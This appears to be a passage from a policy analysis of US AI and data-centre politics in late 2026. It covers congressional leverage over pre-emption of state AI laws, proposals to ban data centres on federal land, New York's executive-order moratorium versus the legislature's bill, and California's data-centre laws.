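Democrats' easiest option on pre-emption is to do nothing, because no freeze on state laws can pass either chamber without their votes. The laws in California, New York and Illinois will then stand unless a court strikes them down. Democrats can also bargain with those votes. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, partly because so many states are passing laws.

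Committee chairs can hold hearings and issue subpoenas (orders to testify or hand over documents) without the president's approval. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts joked on election night that Democrats would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas they would print. According to Lau and colleagues, likely subjects include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, chip exports and the government's use of surveillance. Hearings had already begun under Republican control. Nvidia's Jensen Huang testified on 3 December about a scandal that may have helped advanced chips reach China.

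Congress could do more for AI safety by issuing a subpoena than by holding another televised hearing. It could demand the administration's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models and AI companies' internal records of tests that went wrong. The White House can resist in court for months, but companies tend to hand over at least some of what a committee asks for.

Spending bills give Democrats more direct power. These bills too need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature, but parts of the government close if the two sides don't agree, so both have a reason to settle. Congress could forbid the Justice Department to spend money on suing states over AI laws. Since December 2014, its annual spending laws have included a similar clause that stops the department from interfering with state medical marijuana programmes. Congress could also give the Commerce Department's testing centre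 more staff, which would help whichever bill eventually passes.

### Data centres on public land

Trump and his interior secretary, Doug Burgum, want companies to build data centres on federal land. American Journal News reports that this is partly a way around state and local opposition, since hundreds of municipalities have restricted such projects. A town's zoning rules generally do not bind the federal government on its own land.

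At least a dozen Democrats in Congress have proposed or endorsed bans. Maxine Dexter of Oregon introduced the Protecting Our Public Lands from Data Centers Act on 11 November. Rashida Tlaib of Michigan introduced the No AI Data Centers on Federal Lands Act in July. House Republicans blocked it, and she plans to revive it. Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada, who will chair the Senate's energy committee, is also working on a bill.

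Trump would presumably veto any of these. A clause in the spending bill for Burgum's department might have a better chance, because Dexter's argument is about hunting, fishing and grazing, which matter to many Republican voters in the West. States keep some influence even without a federal ban, because a data centre on federal land that takes power from the local grid still has to deal with a state-regulated utility.

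### New York's two moratoriums

Reports differ on whether New York has a moratorium on data centres because there are two measures, and only one is in force. Hochul imposed that one by executive order in July 2026, and CBS News' *New York enacts country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* confirms that it pauses new construction for a year. The other is a bill that the legislature passed in June and that Hochul must sign or veto by the end of December. American Journal News was probably referring to the bill when it wrote in November that New York's lawmakers were still considering a ban.

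| | Hochul's order | The legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since July, for one year | Awaiting Hochul's decision |
| Smallest project covered | 50 megawatts | 20 megawatts |
| Power supply | No requirement to generate power | Data centres must produce their own, part of it renewable |

WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that Hochul was still ruling out a "flat-out moratorium" in May. She said that 30 pending applications and the scale of the projects changed her mind, and she then made the pause central to her re-election campaign. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, prefers her order to the bill. Companies can accept a one-year pause on the largest sites while officials write the rules, but having to generate their own power would raise their costs for as long as the requirement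 lasted.

After the pause, Hochul wants data centres only where communities agree to them, with $1 million in local benefits for every megawatt, so a 50-megawatt site would bring its town $50 million. East Fishkill adopted a three-year moratorium in June, when a 1,000-megawatt project appeared on the list of requests to join the state's grid, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026). At Hochul's rate, that project would have brought the community $1 billion in benefits.

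Hochul has been less willing to regulate AI itself. In late November she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, but vetoed a bill that would have required AI services to warn users about inaccurate answers. She thought the bill was too broad and worried about free speech, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026).

Sunnucks cites a count of 372 moratoriums and 43 permanent bans on data centres across the country, almost all of them local. At least 15 other states were considering a statewide ban or moratorium in October. California chose regulation, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven data centre bills on 21 September, including one much like a water-use bill he had vetoed a year earlier. The central bill, SB 887, ends exemptions that let some projects avoid an environmental review, but offers faster court proceedings to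 data centres that pay their full connection costs and do not increase the use of fossil fuels. Mondaq's *California’s Governor Signs Nation’s “Most Comprehensive” Data Center Laws* (2026) explains the terms.

### What passes and what stalls

The measures that took effect in 2026 usually needed approval from only a few people. The White House Accord needed seven signatures and no vote. East Fishkill's measure needed a majority of the town board, and Hochul could act alone. A binding federal duty on developers would have to pass both chambers of Congress, with support from at least four Republican senators, and then get either Trump's signature or enough additional Republican votes to override his veto.

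Rules about infrastructure have also done better inside Congress, so the number of vetoes does not explain everything. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which would change how the government issues permits and direct federal regulators to protect ratepayers from data centres' costs. That was 13 more votes than the bill needed, and enough for the Senate to override a veto if the same senators held firm. But it was only an early vote, and the permit changes attract people who want to build more. Infrastructure bills can also fail when one party sees an advantage in blocking them, as the Ratepayer Protection Act did in September, when it fell three votes short. Still, a senator can explain a power bill to voters much more easily than a licence for evaluators of frontier models.

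House leaders of both parties also support restrictions on selling chips to China, and these may become law with the defence bill before the new Congress meets. They could slow Chinese developers, but they would not require any American company to make its models safe.

California, New York and Illinois are the exceptions to this pattern because they have placed binding duties on frontier developers. Democrats controlled the governorship and the legislature in all three. Even there, the strictest provisions were dropped before the governor signed, leaving mainly a duty to disclose. A similar bill in Utah had Republican support but failed because the White House opposed it. Democrats will take full control of six more state governments after November's elections, so the next binding rules for frontier developers are more likely to come from a state than from Washington.
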